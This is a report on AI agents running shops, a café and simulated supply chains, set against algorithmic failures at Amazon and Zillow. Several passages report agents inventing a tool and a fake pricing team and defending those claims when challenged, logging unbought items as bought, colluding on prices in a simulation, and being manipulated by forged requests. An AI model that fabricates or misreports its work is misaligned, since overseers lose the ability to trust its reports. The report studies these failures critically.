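In August, Andon Labs announced that the AI agent Luna had decided to fire an employee. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days. But according to Andon Labs, the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory, and Luna kept forgiving the lateness (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026).

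Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna still suggested a formal warning first and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) explains that people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

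People noticed the problem, pointed the agent to the rule, and asked it a fairly leading question before it "fired" anyone. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

Accounts of the earlier months conflict. Stan reports that Luna had issued escalating warnings and arranged extra training, while etailment reports 27 late arrivals without a warning. Reports also differ on the model. Stan says it was still Sonnet 4.6, while The Star says it was the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. If the replay included the same reminders, it shows little about whether those models would have acted unprompted.

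Luna then went to the other extreme and quickly recommended a replacement who had little experience and had missed the first interview, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026). Opinions of Luna as a boss are mixed. Its messages are friendly and it is generous with days off, but some of the shop's workers described the experience as "nauseating and disgusting".

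### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026. An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, hired the staff and managed almost everything except making and serving the coffee. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café made more than $5,700 in sales within its first weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left.

Mona's ordering was worse than Luna's. It bought 120 eggs for a café that has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf in view of customers, next to the 6,000 napkins. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these stories from Andon Labs' own account.

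The baristas were therefore doing part of the manager's job. One told the news agency AFP that the pay was good, but that Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests, and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Andon Labs would have stepped in if Mona had set a poor salary.

People outside the café also had to deal with Mona's errors. After mistaken orders, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY". It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit and attached its own sketch of a street it had no picture of, so the police sent the application back. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks it is unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. He wants a person to approve any outgoing action that affects others. The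 agent could still set prices and plan shifts on its own, but a person would have to approve many of its orders, where Mona made its most expensive mistakes.

### Pion

In September 2026, Andon Labs began offering its software to others under the name Pion. The user sets a general direction, and a supervising agent called Andonos makes sure the other agents follow it and reports back. The agents have email, a phone line, a browser, banking and a secure computer terminal. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the user can intervene at any level but does not have to. Users therefore stay on the loop only if they keep reading the updates.

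Pion is available as a preview with a waiting list. Andon Labs has acknowledged the risks of unsupervised AI-run companies and calls automated monitoring its top priority, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a report on a French developers' site.

iXBT reports that the businesses on the platform were still losing money when it launched. But Andon Labs says the best models could run a vending machine profitably by late 2025, and it attributes the early losses of the shop and the café to rent and wages. Results from outside users should be more informative, because until now Andon Labs has chosen most of the businesses and supplied many of the stories about them.

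### Why the agents failed

Five causes account for most of these failures, and better models and tools have helped much more with some than with others.

Lost memory has been the most persistent problem. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent has to write things down and look them up later. Agents tend to fail at looking them up. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent runs one vending machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day and never retrieved it. The paper also found no clear link between breakdowns and the moment when the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory alone may not help. Luna's missing handbook, a year and a half later, was much the same problem. In a test shortly before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent named Vendo to buy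 items for the attendees. It lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they were not, and then ordered everything the night before.

The agents' eagerness to please did the most damage in 2025 and has faded the most since. Anthropic traces it to the models' training as helpful assistants, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It also led them to invent things. One agent claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart, and kept describing it in detail after an Andon Labs founder challenged the claim. Another made up a four-person pricing team and gave its members names. Firmer instructions, mandatory price checks and a display of what each item had cost all helped. But Luna was patient with a worker who was late three times out of four, which suggests that the tendency has not disappeared. Removing it entirely could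 create a different problem. Petersson has said that more ruthless models earned more in tests, and he worries about letting such models fire people.

Manipulation works partly through the same tendency, but it also depends on whether the agent can tell who has authority. Claudius could not do this when a customer reported the results of an imaginary vote. Vendo's behavior in the Fortune test suggests some progress. It rejected a letter that an editor had forged on hotel stationery and that named senior colleagues (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The agent also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. This was sensible because the journalist was a customer, but refusing an owner's request to do the same would be alarming. The test involved only a few dozen journalists, so it doesn't show how well the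 agent would resist a professional fraudster.

The evidence on ignorance of the law is mixed. The Stockholm café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. In San Francisco, however, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the workers paid attention to it. All of the agents could have looked up the rules on the web, but they failed to check. In the case of the onions, a passer-by with an unusual piece of knowledge did it for them, but a firm cannot rely on that happening.

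Agents were still making mistakes in 2026 because they had a poor grasp of physical facts, as the eggs show. Some of these errors should be easy to prevent. The café could give its agent a list of the kitchen's equipment and tell it to check the list before ordering food, similar to the price checks that worked in Project Vend. Petersson concedes that agents do better in simpler operations, and that the café and the shop, with their contractors, staff and city regulators, are more complicated than a vending machine.

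### Would people have done better?

At the same June conference, Petersson said of the original vending business, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He thought AI could already replace the people in a vending company, and could replace those in a company like Walmart in perhaps two years.

None of the live experiments can confirm this, because nobody ran a comparable business under human management. A proper control for Andon Market would be a second shop with the same rent and budget but a human manager. For vending machines, assigning half of them to people and comparing the results after six months would cost little. Project Vend's improved results do not confirm it either. People approved the purchases, filled the shelves and stopped the agents from carrying out their worst ideas, so a fair comparison would be between people alone and an agent with human help.

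Simulations allow a closer comparison between agents and people. In the original Vending-Bench, the agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. One person with no experience of the task tried it for five hours and finished with $844, but a single attempt doesn't show how much human results vary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, though its worst run ended at $476 with no sales. In that run, the agent tried to restock the machine before its order had arrived, decided to close the business, and then contacted the FBI because the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

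Scores have risen with each new model since, and Andon Labs has made the test harder. The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in it. In August 2026, three models ran competing machines for a simulated year, making and breaking price agreements. Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because competition probably lowered the second and the first is an estimate of what a good plan could earn, not what any person has earned. Still, the estimate comes from Petersson's own company and is hard to reconcile with the view that people could hardly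 do better.

Ordinary software may be harder for the agents to beat. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had five language models each manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with customer demand based on sales records from real machines. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan, could choose from 1,372 products, and paid 35 yuan for each day someone visited a machine. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple program that reorders stock up to a target level, much like the oat milk software, and adjusts prices by trial and error.

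| Manager | Average final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Simple ordering program | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

Every model made money in every run, a large improvement on the meltdowns of early 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs, so a current model can outperform a competent formula. The other four models never beat it in a combined twelve runs, although some of them are cheap models rather than their makers' best.

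The weaker agents made mundane mistakes. Kimi K3 ordered 80 more units of a product that was not selling when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. DeepSeek paid for a visit to add four items to a machine it had restocked the day before. GLM made four requests to send out stock it did not have, corrected the error, and made the same requests again five days later. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were empty about a quarter of the time. Experience did not help much, since assets grew more slowly near the end than near the start in 13 of the 15 runs.

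Most of these are counting and timing errors, which the simple program avoids at almost no cost. The program could not interview a barista or find a muralist, but an agent could leave the reordering to it and do the rest of the job. Tests by Baek and colleagues, which paired a language model with an ordering formula, also suggest dividing the work this way.

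## Can AI agents run a supply chain without people?

Mistakes by the agents in Andon Labs' shops mostly affected only one business. In a supply chain, a firm's mistaken order looks like real demand to its supplier, so agents that each do a decent job could still produce a bad result together. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* by having language models play all four roles in the Beer Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. The agents' costs were up to 80 percent below the average for student teams, but the same agents could do well in one run and badly in the next.

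### The Beer Game

The Beer Game simulates a supply chain made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. According to *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, an earlier article for managers by Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, Jay Forrester of MIT devised the game to explain puzzling swings in production at General Electric.

Each week, every player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up the chain, or, at the factory, how many to brew. A case in stock costs its holder 50 cents a week. A case that a player owes but cannot deliver goes on a backlog and costs $1 a week. The team's result is the four players' total cost over 20 or 25 weeks.

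The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The retailer's order takes a week to reach the wholesaler, and the beer arrives two weeks after the wholesaler ships it. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 cases a week from then on.

That single change is enough to push orders far above demand. Suppose the retailer raises its order to 8 cases as soon as demand doubles. The larger deliveries start three weeks later, and until then the retailer receives 4 cases a week and sells 8, so its shortage grows to 4 cases, then 8, then 12. A nervous player who adds the whole shortage to each week's order will order 12, 16 and 20 cases. That is 24 extra cases to fill a gap of 12, because the player has forgotten the beer already on its way. The wholesaler sees orders climb to 20 and can't tell that customers are buying only 8.

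### Agents against students

Long and colleagues gave each role to a separate copy of a language model and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. With no special training, agents built on Qwen-3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, had costs 77 percent below the students' average. When every agent could see customer demand and had a spending limit, costs were 80 percent below the students' average, at 652 compared with 3,207 over the 20-week game. The paper's detailed results list the model behind these figures as Qwen2.5 3B, which is older and smaller, so it is unclear which model produced them.

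Older models were much worse. GPT-4o mini incurred more than twice the costs of the average student team, and moving to GPT-5 mini cut those costs by 70 percent.

However, the students' average is a poor guide to how a typical team played. The 20-week comparison rests on only 11 student teams, whose costs ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, whose cost was 208,920. The median team's cost was 1,735. The best agents' costs were still 62 percent lower than that, and slightly lower than the best student team's. But GPT-5 mini without any help averaged 2,142, which is 33 percent lower than the student average but higher than the costs of seven of the 11 teams.

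The agents' performance also depended on what information they were given. Showing all of them the current week's customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the stronger models did worse with the additions than with the current week's demand alone.

Even the wording of the goal affected costs. The researchers changed it from minimising "total costs" to minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which is so similar that a manager would probably not expect the edit to matter. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 percent. The researchers call the effect on stronger models negligible, but their detailed results show that costs rose by 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for the Qwen model.

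### The agent bullwhip

To see how reliable the agents were, Long and colleagues ran the 25-week game 30 times per model, with the same instructions and customer demand each time. GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Qwen-3 4B averaged 1,585, with a worst run of 2,847. A company that got a good result from one run of GPT-5 mini would have learned little about what to expect from the next.

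The researchers call this instability the "agent bullwhip". The ordinary bullwhip effect compares weeks: within one game, orders swing more from week to week at the factory than at the retailer. The agent bullwhip compares runs. It takes one week, say week 15, and measures how much an echelon's order for that week differs between the 30 runs. For two neighbouring echelons, the ratio is:

variance between runs of the upstream echelon's order ÷ variance between runs of the downstream echelon's order

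If the wholesaler's orders in week 15 have a variance of 5 and the distributor's have a variance of 20, the ratio is 4. A ratio above one means the instability grows up the chain. In the Qwen runs, the retailer's orders hardly varied, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most.

The instability also grew over time within each echelon, with agents becoming less predictable even as they gained experience of the game. An agent that happens to order 10 cases instead of 8 in week 6 will have a different stock level in week 9, and so will face a different decision.

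#### Demand or decisions?

Orders can vary because customers behave differently or because the agents do. Long and colleagues separate the two with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance:

total variance = variance of the average order between demand patterns + average variance of orders within one demand pattern

The first term is the demand-driven part and the second is the decision-driven part. Suppose two demand patterns are equally likely. When demand is quiet, the agent orders either 8 or 12 cases, with equal probability. When demand is busy, it orders either 14 or 26, also with equal probability. The average orders are 10 and 20, so the demand-driven part is 25. The variances within the two patterns are 4 and 36, so the decision-driven part is their average, 20. The total variance is 45. Better information about customers could reduce the demand-driven part but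 not the decision-driven part.

The researchers then held customer demand at 4 cases every week, which removed any variation caused by changes in demand. Orders still varied widely between runs, and the variation grew further up the chain and later in the game. The agents could react only to each other and to their own earlier orders.

A small amount of randomness can have a large effect. For a simplified chain in which every echelon follows the order-up-to rule with a smoothed forecast, the paper proves that each further echelon multiplies the variance by at least

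Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

Here θ is the number of periods of demand that the stock target covers, and λ is the fraction of the way the forecast moves toward the latest figure. The oat milk shop described earlier had a three-day target and a forecast that moved a third of the way, so Γ is 4.2. Suppose the retailer's target contains random errors with a standard deviation of one case. Each error raises one order and lowers the next, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2. Three echelons later, at the factory, the variance is at least 2 × 4.2³, or about 148, a standard deviation of about 12 cases. The simplified model allows negative orders, so these numbers are only a rough guide to a real chain.

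### Why voting did not help

A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this for every order, with 10 samples and then with 100. The orders still varied widely between runs, and the extreme ones remained. Using the median answer gave similar results.

The researchers conclude that the models' ordering errors are systematic rather than random. The models overreacted to backlogs and neglected beer already on its way, and taking a vote among 100 answers that all make these mistakes won't correct them.

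This explains the high costs well but only part of the variation, because a model that made the same mistake every time would be consistent. Close votes probably account for some of the rest. If 40 of 100 samples are for an order of 12 cases and 38 are for 20, the next run could easily select 20, and the supply chain will then amplify the difference.

Like the AI chief executive in Project Vend, voting relies on one model to check itself. This limits its use as a substitute for human review, even though it is automatic and fairly cheap.

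### Shared training and spending caps

Two other remedies did work. One was to train the model on the game using group relative policy optimisation. The researchers simulated a batch of complete games and scored each order by the costs that followed it. They compared each score with those for the same role and week in the other games of the batch, then adjusted the model to make better-than-average orders more likely. Customer demand during training was random, averaging between 5 and 20 cases a week, so the model could not memorise the standard pattern.

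A single model was trained on all four roles. Four copies of it then played the game separately, without communicating. The other remedy, a spending cap, needed no training. It limited the agents' spending over the whole game to twice the total customer demand.

| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no cap | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
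| Spending cap only | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Shared training only | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The cap lowered the average cost by 22 percent and the cost of the worst run by 45 percent. These are large reductions for a rule that takes a few lines of code, and the cap also works with models that a firm cannot retrain. Shared training lowered costs further, and no order in any of its runs reached 100 cases. Adding the cap to the trained model improved results only slightly.

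The cap's benefit seems to depend on the length of the game. In the 20-week version, it cut costs by only 3 percent for the Qwen model, but by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta. Instability builds up over time, so the cap can probably prevent more of it in a longer game.

#### Training each echelon by itself

The researchers also trained a separate model for each of the four echelons, using only that echelon's costs, which is closer to what independent companies could do. Average costs were higher than with no training, and extreme orders still appeared late in the game.

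Long and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of cost information from the whole chain. However, the shared training behind their best results also scored each order on the later costs of the echelon that placed it. The clearer difference is that the successful model learned from all four echelons, and each copy then dealt with partners that ordered the same way. Training four separate models on the chain's total cost would help show which of these factors matters.

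Under either explanation, a brewery, a distributor and a supermarket would have to pool their records to train a shared model, and each would have to trust that model with its orders. This would be awkward for real companies, though much easier for one that owns several stages of its supply chain.

### From the game to a real supply chain

The evidence does not fully support Long and colleagues' claim, in their article for managers, that autonomous systems can replace both human-managed supply chains and automated ones that follow rules written by people.

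The agents beat students rather than professionals, but this matters less than it seems to, because earlier studies cited by the researchers found that experienced managers play the Beer Game about as well as students do. A more serious problem is that professional planners have ordering software, and the published comparison includes no simple program that follows the order-up-to rule. The article for managers reports that the newer models often applied this rule themselves. If that is why they did well, ordinary software could do the same job at almost no cost and give the same answer every time.

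Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, tested a simple rule that adjusts the stock target to recent demand, using a version of the game in which weekly demand was a random number from 0 to 8. The rule produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect, but agents built on DeepSeek and GPT models did, even though they were told the range of demand and that it would not change. The variance of the agents' orders rose by 74 to 82 percent along the chain.

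The same experiment helps to explain why agents look so much better than people on average. The variance of orders averaged 39 for agents built on DeepSeek-V3 and 8,434 for students at one university, but the medians were almost equal, at about 19 and 20, because only a few students ordered wildly. In the Georgia Tech results, a handful of teams that did disastrously also pulled up the average. The agents' advantage may therefore come more from avoiding the extreme failures of a few human players than from playing better than a typical person.

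Even GPT-5 mini's worst 25-week run cost less, at 8,644, than the runs of two of the six student teams in the comparison. But variation between an agent's runs is harder to manage than differences between human planners. A firm can find out which planners are good and keep them, whereas the same model with the same instructions produces both the good runs and the bad ones.

#### A short game with known demand

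The headline result comes from one demand pattern, in which demand jumps once and then stays flat, in a game that lasts less than six months. The 80 percent figure also comes from the best of several set-ups that the researchers tried on that pattern, so it probably overstates the agents' performance a little. A fairer test would choose the set-up on one group of demand patterns and score it on another, as the researchers did when they trained their own model.

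However, the models were small or are now outdated, and the strongest models of late 2026 might well order more consistently. GPT-6.1 Sol did well in the vending simulation by Shi and colleagues, but that simulation had only one firm, so its results are not evidence about instability that grows from one firm to the next.

The spending cap has a problem that better models will not solve. The researchers set it at twice the total customer demand, which they knew in advance and a real firm would not. Customers in the 25-week game buy 184 cases, so the cap comes to 368 if each case counts as one unit of spending. A firm that expected demand to stay at 4 cases a week would have forecast 100 cases and set the cap at 200, leaving only 16 cases to build up stock after demand doubled. If demand had tripled instead, customers would have wanted 268 cases, and the cap would have made shortages unavoidable.

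A firm could let someone raise the cap when demand really changes. That person would then have to tell a real surge in demand from an agent's overreaction, a judgement the cap was meant to make unnecessary.

#### What other studies add

Sharing information between firms has long been a standard way to reduce the bullwhip effect, but the results with agents conflict. Jiang and colleagues found that orders varied less when agents could see the stock and backlogs at other stages of the supply chain. Long and colleagues found that inventory data offered little benefit and often made the bullwhip effect worse. The two groups used different models, demand and goals, so a firm would have to test this on its own system.

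Agents can also negotiate with each other. In *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain*, Jannelli, Schöpf and colleagues (2024) let neighbouring agents in a three-echelon chain discuss each order before placing it. This reduced the bullwhip effect by 66 percent with the larger of two Gemini models and by 33 percent with the smaller, compared with agents that only shared information and used a calculation tool. The negotiating agents mostly settled on the average of their two proposals. The researchers still thought real decisions needed a human in the loop because the output was not reliable or explainable enough. The models they tested are more than two years old, so their conclusion about reliability may be out of date.

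Smoother orders do not always lower costs. Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna (2026) point out in *Factory-simulator* that the set-up with the smallest bullwhip effect in that negotiation study was not the cheapest. They built a simulated electronics factory with complications the Beer Game leaves out, such as cash limits, machine breakdowns and full warehouses. In one example, two planning programs both delivered all 40 monitors on time, but one earned 1,766 and the other 1,732, partly because the second bought more material than it needed. A manager who checked only deliveries would miss this difference. So far the researchers have published only four illustrative runs with AI agents, too few to show how well agents cope with these complications.

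Most real supply chains would mix agents, people and ordinary software. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) includes a mixed Beer Game, in which one agent plays with partners that follow fixed rules it does not know. This is a sensible way to test a first agent, but it cannot reveal an agent bullwhip, which needs several unstable agents in a row.

#### Agents at work in retail

People remain close to the decisions in the real and planned uses of AI agents that retailers have described. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a planning assistant at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that stocks more than 10 million products. A planner can ask it for next month's sales plan, and its agents fetch the data, write code to analyse them and propose a target. They also track actual sales against the plan and suggest corrections.

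The assistant cut the time spent on weekly data analysis by about 40 percent, and the rate at which stock was available to fill orders rose by 2 to 3 percent. These gains are smaller than the 80 percent in the Beer Game, but they come from a working business that already had forecasting software and experienced staff. The comparison is with JD.com's earlier performance rather than a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

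*Flowr* (2026) describes a similar division of work for supermarkets. Its ordering agent drafts purchase orders and submits a summary for a supervisor to approve. In one trial, the agent flagged two products whose demand was too uncertain to order without human review. The supervisor remains in the loop, and the agent helps direct their attention.

None of these studies tested the setup most relevant to oversight, in which agents run all four echelons while a person watches and can veto an order. A factory supervisor might easily notice an order for 90 cases when customers buy 8, but smaller swings would be as hard to spot as the oat milk shop's order for 32 cartons.

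### Letting an agent write the rule

An agent can write an ordering program once and let it choose the orders, instead of choosing each one itself. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, gave language models a mathematical description of a type of inventory problem and asked for a program that would work for every problem of that type. The models had one attempt, with no hints about what a good solution looks like, and the program was final before it was run on the test cases.

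Programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat the best published methods on nearly all of 34 inventory problems. On the two problems that involved several stages of a supply chain, its program cut costs by an average of 11 percent compared with a carefully tuned order-up-to rule. The saving was 23 percent when the model could design a solution for each case. Two problems are very few, but they suggest that agents can plan for more than a single shop.

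This approach addresses the decision-driven part of the agent bullwhip at its source, because an ordinary program places the same order whenever it receives the same figures. The ordinary bullwhip effect can remain. People can also read the program and test it on past data before it spends any money, which they cannot do with an order that an agent has not yet generated.

Baek gave exact values for every cost and probability, but real supply chains differ from their descriptions. In earlier tests by Baek and colleagues, a standard ordering formula scored 0.80 on their profit scale when demand was stable, and a language model scored 0.65. When delivery times were random and a quarter of all orders never arrived, the formula scored 0.15 and the model scored 0.35, because the model could infer that an order had gone missing.

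A firm that relies on a fixed program therefore needs someone, or something, to notice when the program no longer fits and to change it. Agents can do part of this too. *Adapting to Evolving Requirements* (2026) presents a system in which agents revise a retailer's warehouse and restocking software when its requirements change. Structured checks of each revision raised the success rate from 72–76 percent to 79–83 percent, so about one revision in five still fails. Someone would have to test each revision before it went live, but this is far less work than approving orders, since the four agents place 100 orders in a single 25-week Beer Game.

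## How do automated operations fail when conditions change suddenly?

An ordering program relies on past data, so it can go badly wrong when customers change their behavior. Researchers call this distribution shift, a change in conditions that makes a system's data a poor guide to the present. The program keeps following its rule without crashing or showing an error message, and the trouble appears weeks later as an empty shelf or a full warehouse.

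### Following the rule into trouble

Suppose a shop uses the same order-up-to rule as the oat milk shop, but its supplier takes four weeks to deliver. Its target is five times the weekly forecast, to cover the four-week lead time and the week until the next order. Each week, the forecast moves 30 percent of the way toward the latest demand. Demand has long been steady at 100 units a week, then doubles for two weeks and returns to 100.

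| Week | Demand | New forecast | New target | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 130 | 650 | 350 |
| 3 | 200 | 151 | 755 | 305 |
| 4 | 100 | 135.7 | 678.5 | about 24 |

Each order replaces the week's sales and adds the change in the target, so it is 200 + 150 in week two and 100 − 76.5 in week four.

The software has applied its rule correctly every time. But the 350 units ordered in week two arrive in week six, when customers are back to buying 100. After the fourth order, the shop has about 679 units in stock or on the way, minus any it owes to waiting customers, but it needs only 500.

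If demand had stayed at 200, the shop would have needed 1,000 units in stock or on the way after its third order, but it would have had only 755. The same three orders therefore leave it 255 units over or 245 units short, depending on what customers do next. The software's total is roughly midway between the amounts needed in the two cases, so it is wrong for both.

Someone who knew why demand had doubled could do much better. If a rival shop had closed for two weeks of repairs, she would hold the forecast at 100, and her orders would match sales. If the rival had gone out of business, she would raise the forecast to 200 at once, order 700 units in week two to reach the new target, and order 200 a week after that.

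Sales data can't show which of these is right, because the figures for weeks two and three are the same in both cases. Changing the 30 percent doesn't solve the problem either, because a faster forecast catches up sooner with a lasting change but overreacts more to a brief one. A sign on the rival's door shows which case it is. An AI agent with web access might find that information as easily as a person could, but the ordering formula has no way to use it.

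### Amazon in March 2020

Amazon handed much of its ordering to software about five years before the coronavirus pandemic. In March 2020, customers who were avoiding shops suddenly wanted far more household staples and medical supplies, and Amazon struggled to keep up.

On 17 March, Amazon's managers changed the priorities. For three weeks, they stopped some purchase orders from brands that sell directly to the company and some shipments from outside merchants, according to a New York Times story preserved by News Sniffer. The pause for merchants would last through at least 5 April, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon prioritizing essentials, medical goods in virus response* (2020). KFF Health News' *Big Reason To Halt Shipments Of Big Screens* (2020) reports that groceries, baby products, pet supplies and health products could still come in, while electronics and toys had to wait.

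For customers, this mostly meant delays. Members of Amazon's Prime service were used to getting orders in a day or two, but Morris (2020), in *Some Amazon Prime shipments won’t arrive for a month due to coronavirus*, found graphics cards with delivery dates four weeks away. Merchants in some product categories could not restock Amazon's warehouses.

The new priorities did not fix the shortages quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that many staples were still hard to find on the site a week later. Business customers could buy an 18-pack of toilet paper that ordinary shoppers could not. Amazon called this an error and corrected it the same day. It was also using software and staff to look for merchants charging outrageous prices for masks and hand sanitiser.

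Amazon's ordering software probably underestimated demand that month, since a forecast based on earlier sales would have given little warning of the surge, but none of these reports explains what the software did. Even with a perfect forecast, Amazon would have faced much the same decision about whether to delay televisions so that a warehouse could unload nappies first. That decision depended on the company's goals, which a forecast can't determine, and it meant giving up sales that Amazon would normally want. People made it using a crude rule, based on product category, that they could apply to thousands of suppliers at once.

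A company that did all its ordering by hand would also have struggled with the shock. Its buyers had no better data on pandemic shopping than the software did, and they would have faced the same crowded warehouses.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow is an American property website known for the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. In 2018 it began buying homes through a new business, Zillow Offers, which made owners a cash offer, did some repairs, and put the home back on the market. Zillow wanted to earn money from fees, and aimed to gain or lose no more than 2 percent on the home itself.

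Such a thin margin required very accurate price forecasts. Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, explained on an earnings call quoted by Fortune (2021) that the business depended on predicting what a home would sell for three to six months later. This delay is similar to the shop's lead time. By the time Zillow learned that an offer was too high, it had made thousands more.

People originally had a large role in Zillow's pricing. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Parker and Putzier (2021), reports that the company employed more than 100 analysts to check the algorithm's figures against comparable sales. Other models then estimated how long each home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate as its initial offer in some markets, which removed the pricing expert from that step.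 The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022) in a shareholder lawsuit describes both arrangements.

#### Too much profit

In early 2021, the pandemic housing boom raised prices faster than Zillow's models predicted, so the company's offers were too low. Its profits on home sales were more than twice what it had expected, but too few owners accepted its offers, and Zillow fell behind both its purchase target and its main rival, Opendoor.

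Zillow responded with Project Ketchup, under which its system added money to the prices that the algorithm and analysts had worked out. In their *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), shareholders cite a former employee who put the average increase at about 4 percent around the start of June and 7 to 8 percent by July.

The plan increased Zillow's home purchases from 1,856 in the first quarter to 3,805 in the second and 9,680 in the third. Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter (Michigan Public, 2021).

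Zillow's analysts noticed that the prices were too high but could do little about it. One recalled valuing a home at $800,000 and then seeing the system add $75,000. He could change other figures in his spreadsheet, but not that addition. Staff could still correct the algorithm's estimate, but the later addition often made the correction pointless. By September 2021, the same analyst recalled, the system was adding money to 90 percent of offers.

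He also reviewed homes that had failed to sell after 60 or 90 days, and always concluded that they would have sold at his own price. He had a stake in that conclusion, because Zillow assessed him partly on the accuracy of his valuations. But other employees raised the same concern in meetings and on internal chat. The machine-learning team answered that the system was working as it should, and another employee heard from his supervisor that the company was willing to take more risk.

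Meanwhile, renovations had fallen behind. According to the complaint, Zillow was paying contractors less per job and asking them to do more jobs, and many refused. The complaint also cites a Business Insider report that each unsold home cost Zillow about $225 a day. Zillow added 6,648 homes to its inventory in the third quarter. At that rate, holding them would cost about $1.5 million a day.

Price growth then slowed. By September, competitors had started buying fewer homes and offering less for them, but Zillow's median purchase price in Phoenix had risen to $475,000, from $351,000 in May.

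On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-flipping business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and warned of another $240 million to $265 million in losses. The business lost more than $880 million that year, according to The Real Deal (2022). In October 2026, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, according to Bishop (2026). It admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval.

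#### Sellers who know their own homes

Zillow also had a problem that would have existed without a boom. According to a GeekWire commentary, owners tend to reject offers that are too low and accept those that are too high, so an algorithm can price past sales accurately and still lose money when a company uses it to buy.

Suppose Zillow makes 200 offers. Half are 5 percent too high and half are 5 percent too low, so they are right on average. Owners accept 16 of the high offers and 4 of the low ones. Zillow has then bought 20 homes and overpaid by an average of 3 percent, which is more than its intended margin. A 10 percent acceptance rate is realistic, because Barton said that only a tenth of the people who asked for an offer and eventually sold their home sold it to Zillow.

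This problem doesn't appear in past sales, because Zillow wasn't making the offers. The company creates this distribution shift by entering the market.

Zillow's own accuracy check also failed to detect the problem. In February 2021, its chief analytics officer said that when owners rejected Zillow's offer and sold elsewhere, the sale price was within 1 percent of that offer. The comparison covered only homes that Zillow did not buy.

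#### The algorithm or the managers?

Barton blamed the forecasts, telling shareholders, "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we ever expected possible." Former employees mostly blamed the managers who raised the offers.

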